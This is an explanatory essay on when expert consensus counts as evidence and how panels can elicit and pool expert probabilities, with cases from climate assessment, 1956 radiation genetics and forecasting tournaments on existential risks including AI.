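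Experts need not be completely independent for their agreement to count as evidence. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that a second expert's agreement adds weight only if she reached it at least partly independently, since a guru's followers add nothing by repeating his view. Miller objects that experts who criticise each other's arguments, or divide up the work, often reach a better conclusion than any of them would alone, although their views then depend on one another. *Expert Consensus in Science* distinguishes consensus that forms spontaneously among researchers from consensus that a group reaches through formal deliberation, which complex questions such as climate change commonly need. Experts who write an assessment deliberate for years, so a reader who only counts them will overestimate how much independent support a finding has.

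### When a consensus amounts to knowledge

Miller proposes a different test. A consensus deserves trust when shared knowledge explains it better than luck, common error or convenience would. He thinks this is likely when three conditions hold together, each of them a matter of degree:

- The members use the same standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their terms. A UN conference on population in Cairo in 1994 seems to have failed this test. According to one study, delegates could agree on its final document partly because they could each interpret phrases such as "reproductive rights" in their own way.
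- Several different kinds of evidence appear to support the conclusion, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
- The people who agree are socially diverse, with different backgrounds, interests and sources of money.

Miller argues that the last condition is needed even when the evidence is varied, using a thought experiment about passive smoking. Suppose studies of several kinds all found that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and you then learned that tobacco companies had helped pay for every study. You would no longer think that knowledge was the best explanation of the agreement, even if you could find no fault in any single study. Diversity also guards against biases that nobody has thought of, much as random assignment does in a medical trial.

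Hulme argues in *Scientific Consensus-seeking* that the IPCC has trouble meeting these conditions. Its authors come from disciplines with different standards of evidence, and choosing them partly by nationality is in tension with choosing them by expertise. On Miller's account, though, a range of nationalities may itself make a consensus better evidence, if the authors are competent. A finding is harder to dismiss as the view of a few rich countries' laboratories if scientists from forty countries reached it.

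### Why a few dissenters can help

Miller counts overwhelming agreement as a consensus even when a few scientists dissent, as with the agreement that HIV causes AIDS. Dellsén goes further and argues that a small amount of dissent often makes agreement better evidence. He uses "consensus" for overwhelming agreement with some dissenters and "unanimity" for agreement with practically no dissenters.

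The calculation about ten experts shows why. If nine of them had copied the tenth, all ten would have given the same answer, so a nine-to-one split rules out copying of that kind. Such a split is about 880 times more likely if the nine are right than if they are wrong. With a 1 per cent chance of copying, unanimous agreement gave a ratio of only 12.

In Dellsén's example, a layperson already knows that a majority of 100 experts accept a theory. The layperson sees a 1 per cent chance of groupthink, which here means that practically all the other experts uncritically adopted the majority's opinion. Without groupthink, each of the others has a 90 per cent chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10 per cent chance if it is false. Agreement supports the theory most strongly when 95 experts accept it. If all 100 do, their agreement supports it only about as strongly as if 86 did.

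The example uses invented numbers, but Dellsén also derives a more general condition. Write M for a large majority with some dissenters and U for unanimity, and assume that experts who think for themselves practically never reach either on a false theory. Then M is better evidence than U if and only if

P(M | true, no groupthink) / P(U | true, no groupthink) > P(M | groupthink) / P(U | groupthink).

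Dissent supports the consensus if it is more typical of independent experts judging a true theory than of experts following a crowd. Dellsén excludes claims that experts could hardly get wrong, such as that the Earth is round, but he thinks the argument applies to human-caused global warming. In a well-known survey of the literature, 97.1 per cent of the abstracts that took a position agreed that humans are causing global warming.

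Agreement among experts can also be stronger evidence when they disagree about related questions. Dellsén argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* that a group which agrees too easily will tend to agree on everything in its field. If climate scientists argue about how fast the ice will melt but agree that people are warming the planet, that is some evidence that they do not agree merely out of habit. This works only for related questions, so disagreement among physicists about the existence of God does not make their agreement about electrons more credible.

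### The geneticists of 1956

In the mid-1950s the US National Academy of Sciences asked a panel of leading American geneticists to judge how much atomic radiation people could safely receive. The geneticists thought disagreement would damage their credibility. Their work appeared in 1956 in the report *The Biological Effects of Atomic Radiation*. In *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), the philosopher and historian John Beatty studied how they weighed the benefits of consensus against those of reporting accurately how far they disagreed.

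The geneticists chose to present a consensus, and their report gave agreed positions on the main questions, including how many mutations different doses of radiation would probably cause. According to Dellsén's summary of Beatty's study, they withheld how much they disagreed about how to calculate the results and how uncertain the results were. Miller describes two motives that Beatty identified. The geneticists worried that physicists would claim radiation safety for themselves if geneticists did not present a united front, and they believed that the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty.

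Neither motive has anything to do with radiation, so the members would have had the same reasons to agree on a dose that was ten times too high. Their agreement was therefore poor evidence that the dose was right. If they had argued over methods openly, readers might have had more reason to trust whatever they really agreed on. But according to Miller, they also disagreed about the safe doses themselves. If so, disclosing those disagreements would have rightly reduced confidence in the report's central figures.

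*Masking Expert Disagreement*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a paper by Beatty that gives a further reason why experts hide their disagreements. Experts who disagree openly can still point to their track record on earlier questions. If they have no record, or a bad one, playing down their disagreements might be "crucial to gaining the public's confidence". The post asks whether the public may then infer that experts who hide their disagreements have an unimpressive record. That inference would be unfair to some of them, but a reader who has only the agreed text cannot tell which.

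### What members believe and what they let stand

Beatty's analysis relies on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's idea that a group can hold a position that few of its members believe. The members need only agree to let it stand as the group's position and to defend it when they speak for the group. Miller accepts this account of consensus and doesn't consider such a consensus dishonest in itself. Physicists who disagree completely about what quantum mechanics means can still jointly accept its equations and work with them.

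Readers of an assessment need to know whether its authors all judged a statement to be true or only agreed not to block it. Suppose six of a panel's ten authors put the yearly risk of some catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 and the other four put it at 1 in 1,000. After a long meeting, they all let the sentence "the risk is low but uncertain" stand. The jury theorem is about what each expert judges to be true, but the ten signatures show only that nobody insisted on blocking the sentence. A reader who counted them as ten judgements that the risk is low would badly overestimate the evidence. The IPCC's consensus also shows only that nobody insisted on blocking the text.

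Beatty and Moore (2010), in *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, argue that a lack of unanimity is no reason to doubt a group of scientists, and that demanding unanimity harms both the discussion and its transparency. A conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it. For joint positions, they recommend "deliberative acceptance", which concerns partly the substance and partly the procedure. On a natural reading, a dissenter can think the conclusion is wrong and still accept that the group reached it fairly and may present it as its own.

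Beatty and Moore also think that a "non-dismissible minority" improves deliberation. The majority has to answer a competent minority with serious arguments, and a reader who can see the exchange knows that the conclusion held up against informed objections. In the ten-author case, the panel could report that six members favoured the lower figure and four the higher, and that all ten considered the discussion fair. A reader would learn more from that than from "low but uncertain".

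The proposal's weak point is that somebody has to decide which minorities are non-dismissible. A majority can dismiss a good argument too easily, as the IPCC authors did when reviewers questioned the Himalayan glacier date. A minority that dislikes the result can also refuse to call the procedure fair, which would restore the veto that Beatty and Moore want to remove. A panel could reduce both dangers by letting people outside the author team judge whether the majority has answered the objections.

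### One voice or several

Some scholars of science policy doubt that governments should want a single view from experts. According to Hulme, Andy Stirling argued in 2010 that democratic decisions go better when expert advice keeps several interpretations open. Daniel Sarewitz wrote in 2011 that science would be more useful to politics if it "articulated the broadest set of plausible interpretations, options and perspectives".

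Hulme collects three arguments for this view. Requiring consensus can push experts to agree too early, and he thinks expert elicitation would have served the IPCC better in the dispute over Antarctic ice. Giving credible minorities an official place can add to a report's authority by showing that the procedure was fair. Finally, courts and parliaments decide by majority without losing their authority.

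The analogy with courts is the least convincing of these. A split court can still order the losing side to pay, and the order holds even if nobody finds the majority's reasoning persuasive. An assessment panel has no power to stop a government from believing the minority.

Hulme is more persuasive about the risks of claiming too much agreement. In the foreword to the IPCC's 1990 report on the physical science, John Houghton wrote that the report could not accommodate a minority of opinions, but was authoritative because of the "high degree of consensus" among authors and reviewers. Many of the IPCC's critics also assume that science done properly ends in unanimity, so they can claim that the report has failed by producing just one qualified dissenter. A panel that had never based its authority on agreement would be less exposed to this tactic.

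In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani defends seeking consensus in AI policy, a field that has little of it. He argues that the field has many sources of evidence and some bodies that summarise it, but had no established process for forming a consensus when he wrote. He wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to provide one through a standing working group, a track for papers that try to resolve disputes, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after.

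His examples show what governments could gain. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the "state of the art", but researchers have not agreed which methods those are. Regulators have also used the amount of computing power used in training to decide which models to regulate. Some researchers support such thresholds, some consider them a poor measure of risk, and others would use them only alongside other measures. A regulator who receives all three views unranked still has to write a rule. This is a difficulty for Stirling and Sarewitz, because a government given a broad enough set of views can pick whichever suits it.

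Bommasani anticipates the objection that AI researchers disagree too much to reach a consensus. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before they reached one, and that people who disagree about the main question can often agree on something useful, such as the need for better measurements or a procedure for reducing the uncertainty. He concedes that seeking consensus may play down extreme outcomes, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. His proposal is therefore more promising as a way to reach agreement on testing methods than on the probability of a catastrophe.

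Miller's condition about diversity raises another problem, because many people who attend NeurIPS work for AI companies and the conference depends heavily on those companies for money. Bommasani believes conflict-of-interest rules like those for reviewing papers could deal with this. These rules might handle individual conflicts, but if most of a field has ties to the companies a policy would regulate, excluding those with a conflict could leave few experts to take part.

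### Manufactured doubt

Open dissent also helps people who want to delay action. In what historians call the "tobacco strategy", an industry finds scientists who disagree with an inconvenient finding and publicizes their views. Hawks writes in *Consilience, convergence, and consensus* that corporate interests fund and promote studies that contradict mainstream results, and that many people are more receptive to a scientific idea if they learn that it reflects a consensus. If a panel printed every objection, such interests would not have to look for dissenters. But leaving objections out is also risky. Hawks adds that a few vocal dissenters are enough to make statements of consensus look like an attempt to suppress debate.

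Dellsén thinks that if campaigners can find a few climate scientists who reject the consensus, the public should trust the consensus more, contrary to what the industry intends, because the dissent suggests that the other scientists were free to reject it too. This argument is too optimistic about paid dissent. A company that offers enough money will probably find a dissenter whether or not the rest of the field is conforming, and by Dellsén's own condition such a dissenter adds no support to the consensus. A reader has to know where the dissent came from before drawing any conclusion from it.

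In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), Kristen Intemann and Inmaculada de Melo-Martín consider several proposed signs of harmful dissent, such as critics acting in bad faith, ignoring the rules of scientific debate, or exposing the public to unfair risks. They argue that none of these reliably separates harmful dissent from the kind that science needs. Motives are hard to establish, for example, and a critic with a financial interest may still have found a real error. If they are right, a panel has no reliable way to publish legitimate dissent while leaving out the harmful kind. Intemann and de Melo-Martín are more concerned with making scientists trustworthy, and they point out that policy disputes often depend on values, which no scientific consensus can settle.

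Their argument is a good reason not to ban dissenters from a report over their funding, but a panel can still treat arguments differently. It can require a dissenter to cite evidence, reply to the majority's answer and disclose any funding, and it can state how many experts hold each view. Dellsén similarly recommends that scientists who speak in public as experts report the distribution of opinion in their field rather than their own opinion, because a lone dissenter who gets half the airtime gives a false picture of the evidence.

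### The premises applied to catastrophic risks

The premise that experts judge independently and are usually right holds fairly well for asteroid impacts, because a shared mistake about orbits would probably show up in the crater record. The agreement between estimates going back to 1941 is therefore fairly strong evidence. For other risks, apparently wide agreement may rest on a single source, as it did for early projections that included collapsing Antarctic ice cliffs. AI researchers' judgments may also not be independent, because they read the same papers, attend the same conferences and often work for the same few companies.

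It is even harder to show that the experts are usually right, since nobody can check a forecast of extinction against the outcome. If experts on a question are usually wrong, their agreement is misleading, and outsiders could not tell. The jury theorem also assumes a question with a right answer, such as whether a virus can spread through the air. An estimate that a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening this century is not right or wrong in that sense, even if all ten experts give it.

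These experts lack a track record, so they also have the motive Beatty described for hiding their disagreements. A unanimous report on extinction risk should therefore reassure readers less than one on the safety of a bridge.

The premise that laypeople cannot judge the evidence is sound for virology or orbital mechanics but less clear for nuclear war, where a minister who has been through an international crisis may know more about how leaders behave than most of the panel. Laypeople can also judge the process that produced an agreement, as the philosopher Miriam Solomon argues in *Scientific consensus needs dissent*. They can ask who paid the experts, whether critics took part and whether anyone had reason to keep quiet. Deciding who the experts are is a more awkward problem. When subject experts and successful forecasters disagree about the chance of extinction, as they did in the forecasting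 tournament, a minister has to choose between two groups that each have a claim to expertise. The geneticists of 1956 feared that the public would have to make a similar choice between them and the physicists.

Agreement can still be the best guide to narrower questions, such as whether the cost of making DNA has fallen or whether a given laboratory method works. To help readers judge how much an agreed finding is worth, a panel could ask each author for a private answer before the first meeting and publish the tally, without names, beside the final text. If nine of the ten authors already held the view, readers would know that pressure in the meeting did not produce the agreement, although the authors might still share data or training. If only four held it, the other six changed their minds during the discussion, and the report should explain why.

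## Reporting ranges and combining expert probabilities

A panel that collects its authors' private answers has to decide how to ask for them and whether to publish them separately or combined. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from experts. Pooling combines several experts' probabilities into one using a stated formula. In 2007 Oppenheimer and colleagues recommended elicitation to the IPCC for questions its models could not answer, and in 2018 Oppenheimer helped run an elicitation on the ice sheets.

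### How an elicitation works

Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, describe that exercise in detail, and Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give general advice on the same method. A careful elicitation goes through these steps:

1. The organisers write questions that have a definite answer, even if nobody knows it yet. Bamber and colleagues asked how much ice Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica would each gain from snowfall and lose through melting and through flow into the sea by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. They specified warming of 2°C or 5°C instead of a level of emissions, so that disagreements about the climate's sensitivity would not affect the answers.
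2. They recruit experts. Bamber and colleagues invited 31 active researchers, of whom 13 came to a workshop in Washington and nine to another near London.
3. One or two specialists try out the questions and point out ambiguities. Anyone who helps to write the test questions in step 5 cannot take part later.
4. The experts practise expressing uncertainty. For each quantity they give a low value that they think has a 5 per cent chance of being too high, a middle value that is as likely to be too high as too low, and a high value that has a 5 per cent chance of being too low. The low and high values mark a 90 per cent range.
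5. The experts discuss what the questions mean and then answer alone, giving their reasons. They also answer seed questions, which test them on facts that the organisers know or will soon learn. One seed question in an earlier study asked how much mass Iceland's nine main ice caps had gained or lost in 2009–10.
6. The organisers show the experts provisional results and let them revise their answers. Few did so in 2018.

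Although the experts had discussed the ice-sheet questions as a group before answering, two of the 22 misunderstood what they were being asked to estimate. Bamber and colleagues excluded those two experts' answers. If the misunderstanding had gone unnoticed, the published range would have combined answers to different questions.

### Three formulas for four experts

Suppose four experts put the probability of a catastrophe this century at 0.1, 1, 5 and 20 per cent. The range is 0.1 to 20 per cent. A panel that wants a single figure could use the arithmetic mean, which adds the estimates and divides by their number:

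(0.1 + 1 + 5 + 20) / 4 = 6.5 per cent.

It could also use the median, the middle estimate. With an even number of experts this is the midpoint of the two middle estimates, here 3 per cent.

The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so a probability *p* corresponds to odds of *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*). For *n* experts, the pooled odds and the pooled probability are

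*o* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*) and *p* = *o* / (1 + *o*).

The four experts' odds are about 0.0010, 0.0101, 0.0526 and 0.25. The fourth root of their product is 0.0191, which gives a probability of 1.9 per cent. The same four answers therefore support a headline of 1.9, 3 or 6.5 per cent, depending on the formula. The formulas also react differently when one expert changes her mind:

| Estimates (per cent) | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
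|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1, 5, 20 | 6.5 | 3 | 1.9 |
| 0.001, 1, 5, 20 | 6.5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 0.1, 1, 5, 40 | 11.5 | 3 | 2.4 |

The highest estimate dominates the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is sensitive to very low estimates, and a single estimate of zero makes it zero. The median does not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are, so it limits the influence of outliers, including any that happen to be right.

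Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds, partly because it gives the same result whether the panel pools its estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose all four experts see a test result that is ten times more likely if the danger is real. Each multiplies her odds by ten, and the geometric mean rises from 1.9 to 16 per cent in either order. The arithmetic mean gives 41 per cent if the panel pools first and 29 per cent if the experts update first.

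*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean instead, using the case of a layperson who hears 10 per cent from one expert and 1 per cent from another and does not know which to trust. If she gives each expert an even chance of being right, the ordinary rules of probability give 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 per cent, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of odds would give 3.2 per cent.

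The better formula depends on where the estimates come from. When experts have all weighed the same evidence and differ in judgement, the geometric mean is reasonable. When the estimates come from rival models, only one of which can be correct, the arithmetic mean fits better. If half of a panel believed that smoke from a nuclear war would stay in the stratosphere and half believed that rain would wash it out, a geometric mean of their estimates would have no obvious meaning. A panel should choose its formula before it sees the estimates, so that nobody can pick the formula that gives the result they prefer.

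### Weighting experts by their test results

These formulas weight every expert equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised an alternative, now known as the Classical Model, which weights experts by their performance on seed questions. Each expert's weight is the product of two scores.

The first is calibration. If an expert states her uncertainty correctly, 5 per cent of the true answers should fall below her low values, 45 per cent between her low and middle values, 45 per cent between her middle and high values, and 5 per cent above her high values. Write *p*ⱼ for these four expected shares, *s*ⱼ for the shares that actually occur and *M* for the number of seed questions. The mismatch is

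*r* = 2*M* × Σ *s*ⱼ ln(*s*ⱼ / *p*ⱼ).

The calibration score *C* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch of at least *r* by chance. Analysts read it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions, and one true answer falls below her ranges, one above them and eight inside them, four on each side of her middle values. She scores 0.83, which Hanea and Nane give as the maximum for ten questions. An overconfident colleague scores about 0.002 if three true answers fall below his ranges, three above them and four inside them, two on each side of his middle values.

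The second score, information, rewards narrow ranges. For each question, analysts take an interval wide enough to hold every expert's values and the true answer, and add a tenth of its length at each end. If *r*ⱼ is the share of this interval that lies in an expert's *j*th section, her information score *I* is the average of Σ *p*ⱼ ln(*p*ⱼ / *r*ⱼ) over the questions. On an interval from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who answers 10, 50 and 90 scores 0.04. Her weight is then

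*w* = *C* × *I* if *C* reaches a chosen cut-off, and 0 if it does not,

and the analysts rescale the weights so that they add up to one. Calibration usually dominates. In the ice-sheet study the calibration scores varied by seven orders of magnitude and the information scores only by a factor of three, so an expert could gain little by giving narrow ranges that turned out to be wrong.

The pooled forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, warn against averaging the ends of the experts' ranges instead. If one expert is 90 per cent sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1 and another is equally sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts think very unlikely. Averaging the distributions keeps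 both of the original ranges as separate possibilities.

Suppose that, of the four experts who each gave a single probability, the one at 1 per cent earned a weight of 0.6, the one at 5 per cent earned 0.4 and the other two fell below the cut-off. The pooled probability would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 per cent. The lowest and highest estimates would not affect it, although a panel could still publish them.

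There is good evidence that some experts are better calibrated than others. Cooke and colleagues examined 49 studies with 530 experts, and about three-quarters of the experts failed a standard test of calibration at the 5 per cent level. To check whether the differences were due to luck, they shuffled the answers among the members of each panel a thousand times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration was higher than in 95 per cent of the shuffled versions, whereas chance would have produced two or three such studies.

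There is more disagreement about whether the weights improve the pooled forecast. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that Cooke and a colleague compared the methods using the same product of scores and the same seed questions that set the weights. Cooke and colleagues addressed the second problem in later tests by setting the weights on about 80 per cent of each study's seed questions and testing them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies, though still by Cooke's own measure. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) also cites uncertainty about any other weights as a point in favour of equal weights. The calibration formula also assumes that seed questions are independent, and *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*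 (2026) proposes a correction for when they are not.

### What the ice-sheet experts expected

Bamber and colleagues gave weight to experts whose calibration score exceeded 0.01. Eight of the remaining 20 passed, six from the Washington workshop and two from the one near London. Their pooled estimates for 2100 were:

| Warming by 2100 | Rise from ice sheets: median | 90% range | Total sea-level rise: median | 90% range |
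|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 3–81 cm | 69 cm | 36–126 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 7–178 cm | 111 cm | 62–238 cm |

The upper end for 5°C is more than twice the 98 centimetres at the top of the IPCC's main range in 2013. Part of the difference is that the IPCC's range was designed to leave more probability outside it. Even after adjusting for this and for differences in temperature, Bamber and colleagues put the top of the ice-sheet contribution at 94 centimetres, compared with the IPCC's 35. Experts had also become less certain since a similar elicitation in 2012. Researchers had found new ways the ice could retreat, but not how likely they were.

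The choice of weights can change the estimate substantially. In an earlier trial with nine experts, for 3°C of warming, equal weights gave an average sea-level rise of 61.5 centimetres from the ice sheets by 2100. Performance weights, which counted only two of the nine, gave 33.5 centimetres. In 2018 the cut-off that maximised the pooled score would again have counted only two experts. Bamber and colleagues chose a lower cut-off to keep both workshops represented, and the pooled score was hardly worse. An international panel would be under much more pressure to lower the cut-off, because governments would notice if every expert from their region had a weight of zero.

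The weights can also depend heavily on which seed questions are used. Cooke and colleagues recalculated them for the ice-sheet study with each possible set of 13 of its 16 seed questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 sets, and seven of those eight received no weight in some sets and all of it in others. Cooke and colleagues conclude that their tests support the method in general but not any particular set of weights. The scores of Bamber and colleagues' broader combination were steadier, changing little when any single seed question was removed.

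The experts in the study also gave their views on causes, and the pooled range would have concealed some of their disagreement. Eighteen of the 22 attributed the recent acceleration of ice loss in Greenland largely or entirely to outside influences such as warming. On West Antarctica, seven gave more weight to such influences, seven thought natural variability was largely responsible, and eight weighted the two equally. A government that wanted to reduce the uncertainty could learn more from that split than from the width of the range.

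### The same mean and different advice

A central value can hide a sharp division among experts. Suppose all ten members of one panel put the chance of a catastrophe at 5 per cent, while on a second panel five members say 0.1 per cent and five say 9.9 per cent. The arithmetic mean and the median are both 5 per cent for each panel. The geometric mean of odds differs, giving 5 per cent for the first panel and 1 per cent for the second, but nobody on the second panel believes 1 per cent either.

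If the catastrophe would cost 10 trillion dollars, a 5 per cent probability means an expected loss of 500 billion, so a measure that prevents it for 200 billion is worth buying. A government that has to decide today and trusts both camps equally should buy the measure in either case.

The advice differs if there is time for research. Suppose a study could show which camp is right before the danger arrives. With the second panel, there is an even chance that the study would vindicate the high estimate, and the government would then spend the 200 billion. Otherwise it would save the money and accept an expected loss of 10 billion. The average cost is

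0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 10 = 105 billion dollars,

which is 95 billion less than buying the measure at once. The government should therefore be willing to pay up to 95 billion for the study. On the first panel there are no camps for a study to decide between. A report that gave only "5 per cent" would omit the most useful thing the second panel knows. "Between 0.1 and 9.9 per cent" would be better, but it could equally describe ten experts spread evenly across the range for ten different reasons.

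### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to combine forecasts of catastrophic risk, the forecasting tournament mentioned earlier, ended with two camps of this kind. Subject experts thought human extinction more likely than successful forecasters did. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change or long-run risks in general. The others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years.

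Forecasting tournaments normally reward accurate forecasts, which does not work for events decades away. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had pointed out that feedback comes slowly and that short-term indicators of long-run outcomes are hard to find. The tournament therefore also paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. The organisers hoped to test whether these skills are an early sign of reliable long-range judgement.

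Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks* gives the main results. A catastrophe here meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, a lower threshold than the collapse of civilisation. The median forecasts were:

| By 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
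| Extinction through AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction through nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war in percentage points, but the experts' estimate of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and seven times for nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so the disagreement was partly about risk in general. Different prior assumptions about how fragile civilisation is could explain that pattern, but specialist knowledge of one technology could not easily do so.

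*The Extinction Tournament* describes the original hope of producing consensus estimates that combined the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after months of argument neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when their forecasts won't soon be tested. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These participants also overestimated how worried the others were.

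Some participants blamed the format. In comments below the announcement, they recalled hastily written notes, large teams of anonymous usernames and replies that took more than a week. One commenter reported that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. Another participant had wanted calls in which people could examine each other's assumptions. Written argument and prize money were therefore not enough to bring the groups together, but better discussions might have done more. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people from the two sides, which put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20 and 0.12 per cent, to look for the sources of their disagreement.

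### Checking the forecasters

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. Both groups did much better than a sample of the educated public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending current trends.

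The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI progress but less accurate on clean technology. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and the experts gave them 24.6 per cent. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3 per cent and the experts 8.6 per cent. On clean technology, the experts expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

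The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. But accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, so a panel could not have used it to decide whether 6 per cent or 1 per cent was the better estimate of extinction risk. The experts on AI were less surprised by its progress, but this is not enough reason to side with them, because fast progress is only one part of an argument that AI will cause extinction, and the other parts remain untested.

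The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, gives the survey's forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive. The survey defined this as a commercial system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals at almost all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If the panel does agree by then, the median expert expected the system in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, but their median year was 2047.

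On this question the two groups nearly agree, and the superforecasters expect the earlier date. Their views of AI's overall impact also moved closer together. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rating of its likely impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale, rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. These results suggest that events can change people's minds when argument does not, but they do not show that the dispute about extinction has narrowed, because the tournament's questions were different. AI may also still be progressing faster than forecast. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80 per cent success, and a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

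### Skill on test questions and unprecedented events

Cooke's method assumes that experts who do well on seed questions will do well on the questions that matter, and Hanea and Nane call this one of its main assumptions. It is reasonable for next year's Salmonella cases but much less secure for a catastrophe that has never happened. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* makes this objection about the ice sheets, where poorly understood processes could produce changes that nobody has observed. It adds that experts have been overconfident even about physical constants such as the speed of light.

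Defenders of the method can reply that seed questions mainly detect overconfidence, which makes estimates worse on any subject. Someone whose 90 per cent ranges miss the true answer six times in ten on questions about existing glaciers probably gives ranges that are too narrow for future ones as well. This is a good reason to discount that person's ranges, but good calibration on seed questions does not show that a glaciologist knows how an ice sheet will behave at 5°C. The tournament's results support the same caution, since neither side of the long-run dispute was more accurate on short-run questions.

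The Classical Model is also hard to apply to catastrophic risks because it works with quantities, such as centimetres or numbers of cases, and is rarely used for yes-or-no events. Hanea and Nane advise against mixing the two kinds of question, because experts who are good at one may not be good at the other. A panel could ask only for quantities, such as the number of deaths in the worst pandemic of the century. But experts give only their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand lies far above the 95th. The method spreads the top 5 per cent of probability evenly between the 95th percentile and an arbitrary ceiling. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet* found that projections depended considerably on how analysts turned expert judgements into probability curves, especially at the extremes.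 The analysts' assumption could therefore affect a panel's estimates of catastrophic outcomes more than the experts' judgements do.

Performance weights therefore suit the intermediate questions best. A panel could use them for estimates of the future cost of making DNA or the number of laboratories able to build a virus, and leave estimates of extinction risk unweighted.

### Who chooses the experts

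The people who choose the experts largely determine the range. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement regard extinction as an urgent problem. Experts who thought the subject silly were unlikely to spend months on it. Recruiting different experts could have produced a lower median or a wider spread from the same evidence.

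Another defect of the full range is that it depends only on the lowest and highest estimates. Adding members to a panel can widen it but never narrow it. With 100 experts, a range of 0.001 to 60 per cent might reflect one expert at each end and 98 whose estimates fall between 1 and 3 per cent. A panel can address this by also reporting the range that contains the middle half of the estimates.

Running two panels can test whether the selection of experts was biased. Before the European Union used the Classical Model to study nuclear accidents, authorities in Brussels required separate teams to recruit different experts and follow the same procedure, and the results largely agreed. Bamber and colleagues also found generally good agreement between their American and European workshops. A second panel costs more, and comparing the two cannot detect a bias that both groups share. For AI, a second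 panel would reveal little if both teams recruited from the same few companies, but it could be valuable if one recruited from economics or engineering safety.

### What a precise figure can conceal

The wording of a question can enormously change people's estimates of small probabilities. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower than those given by people asked for percentages. An institute staff member expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because many of them had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic answered that even an effect a thousand times smaller would change the conclusions. A panel could ask half of its experts for odds and the other half for percentages, and publish both sets of results.

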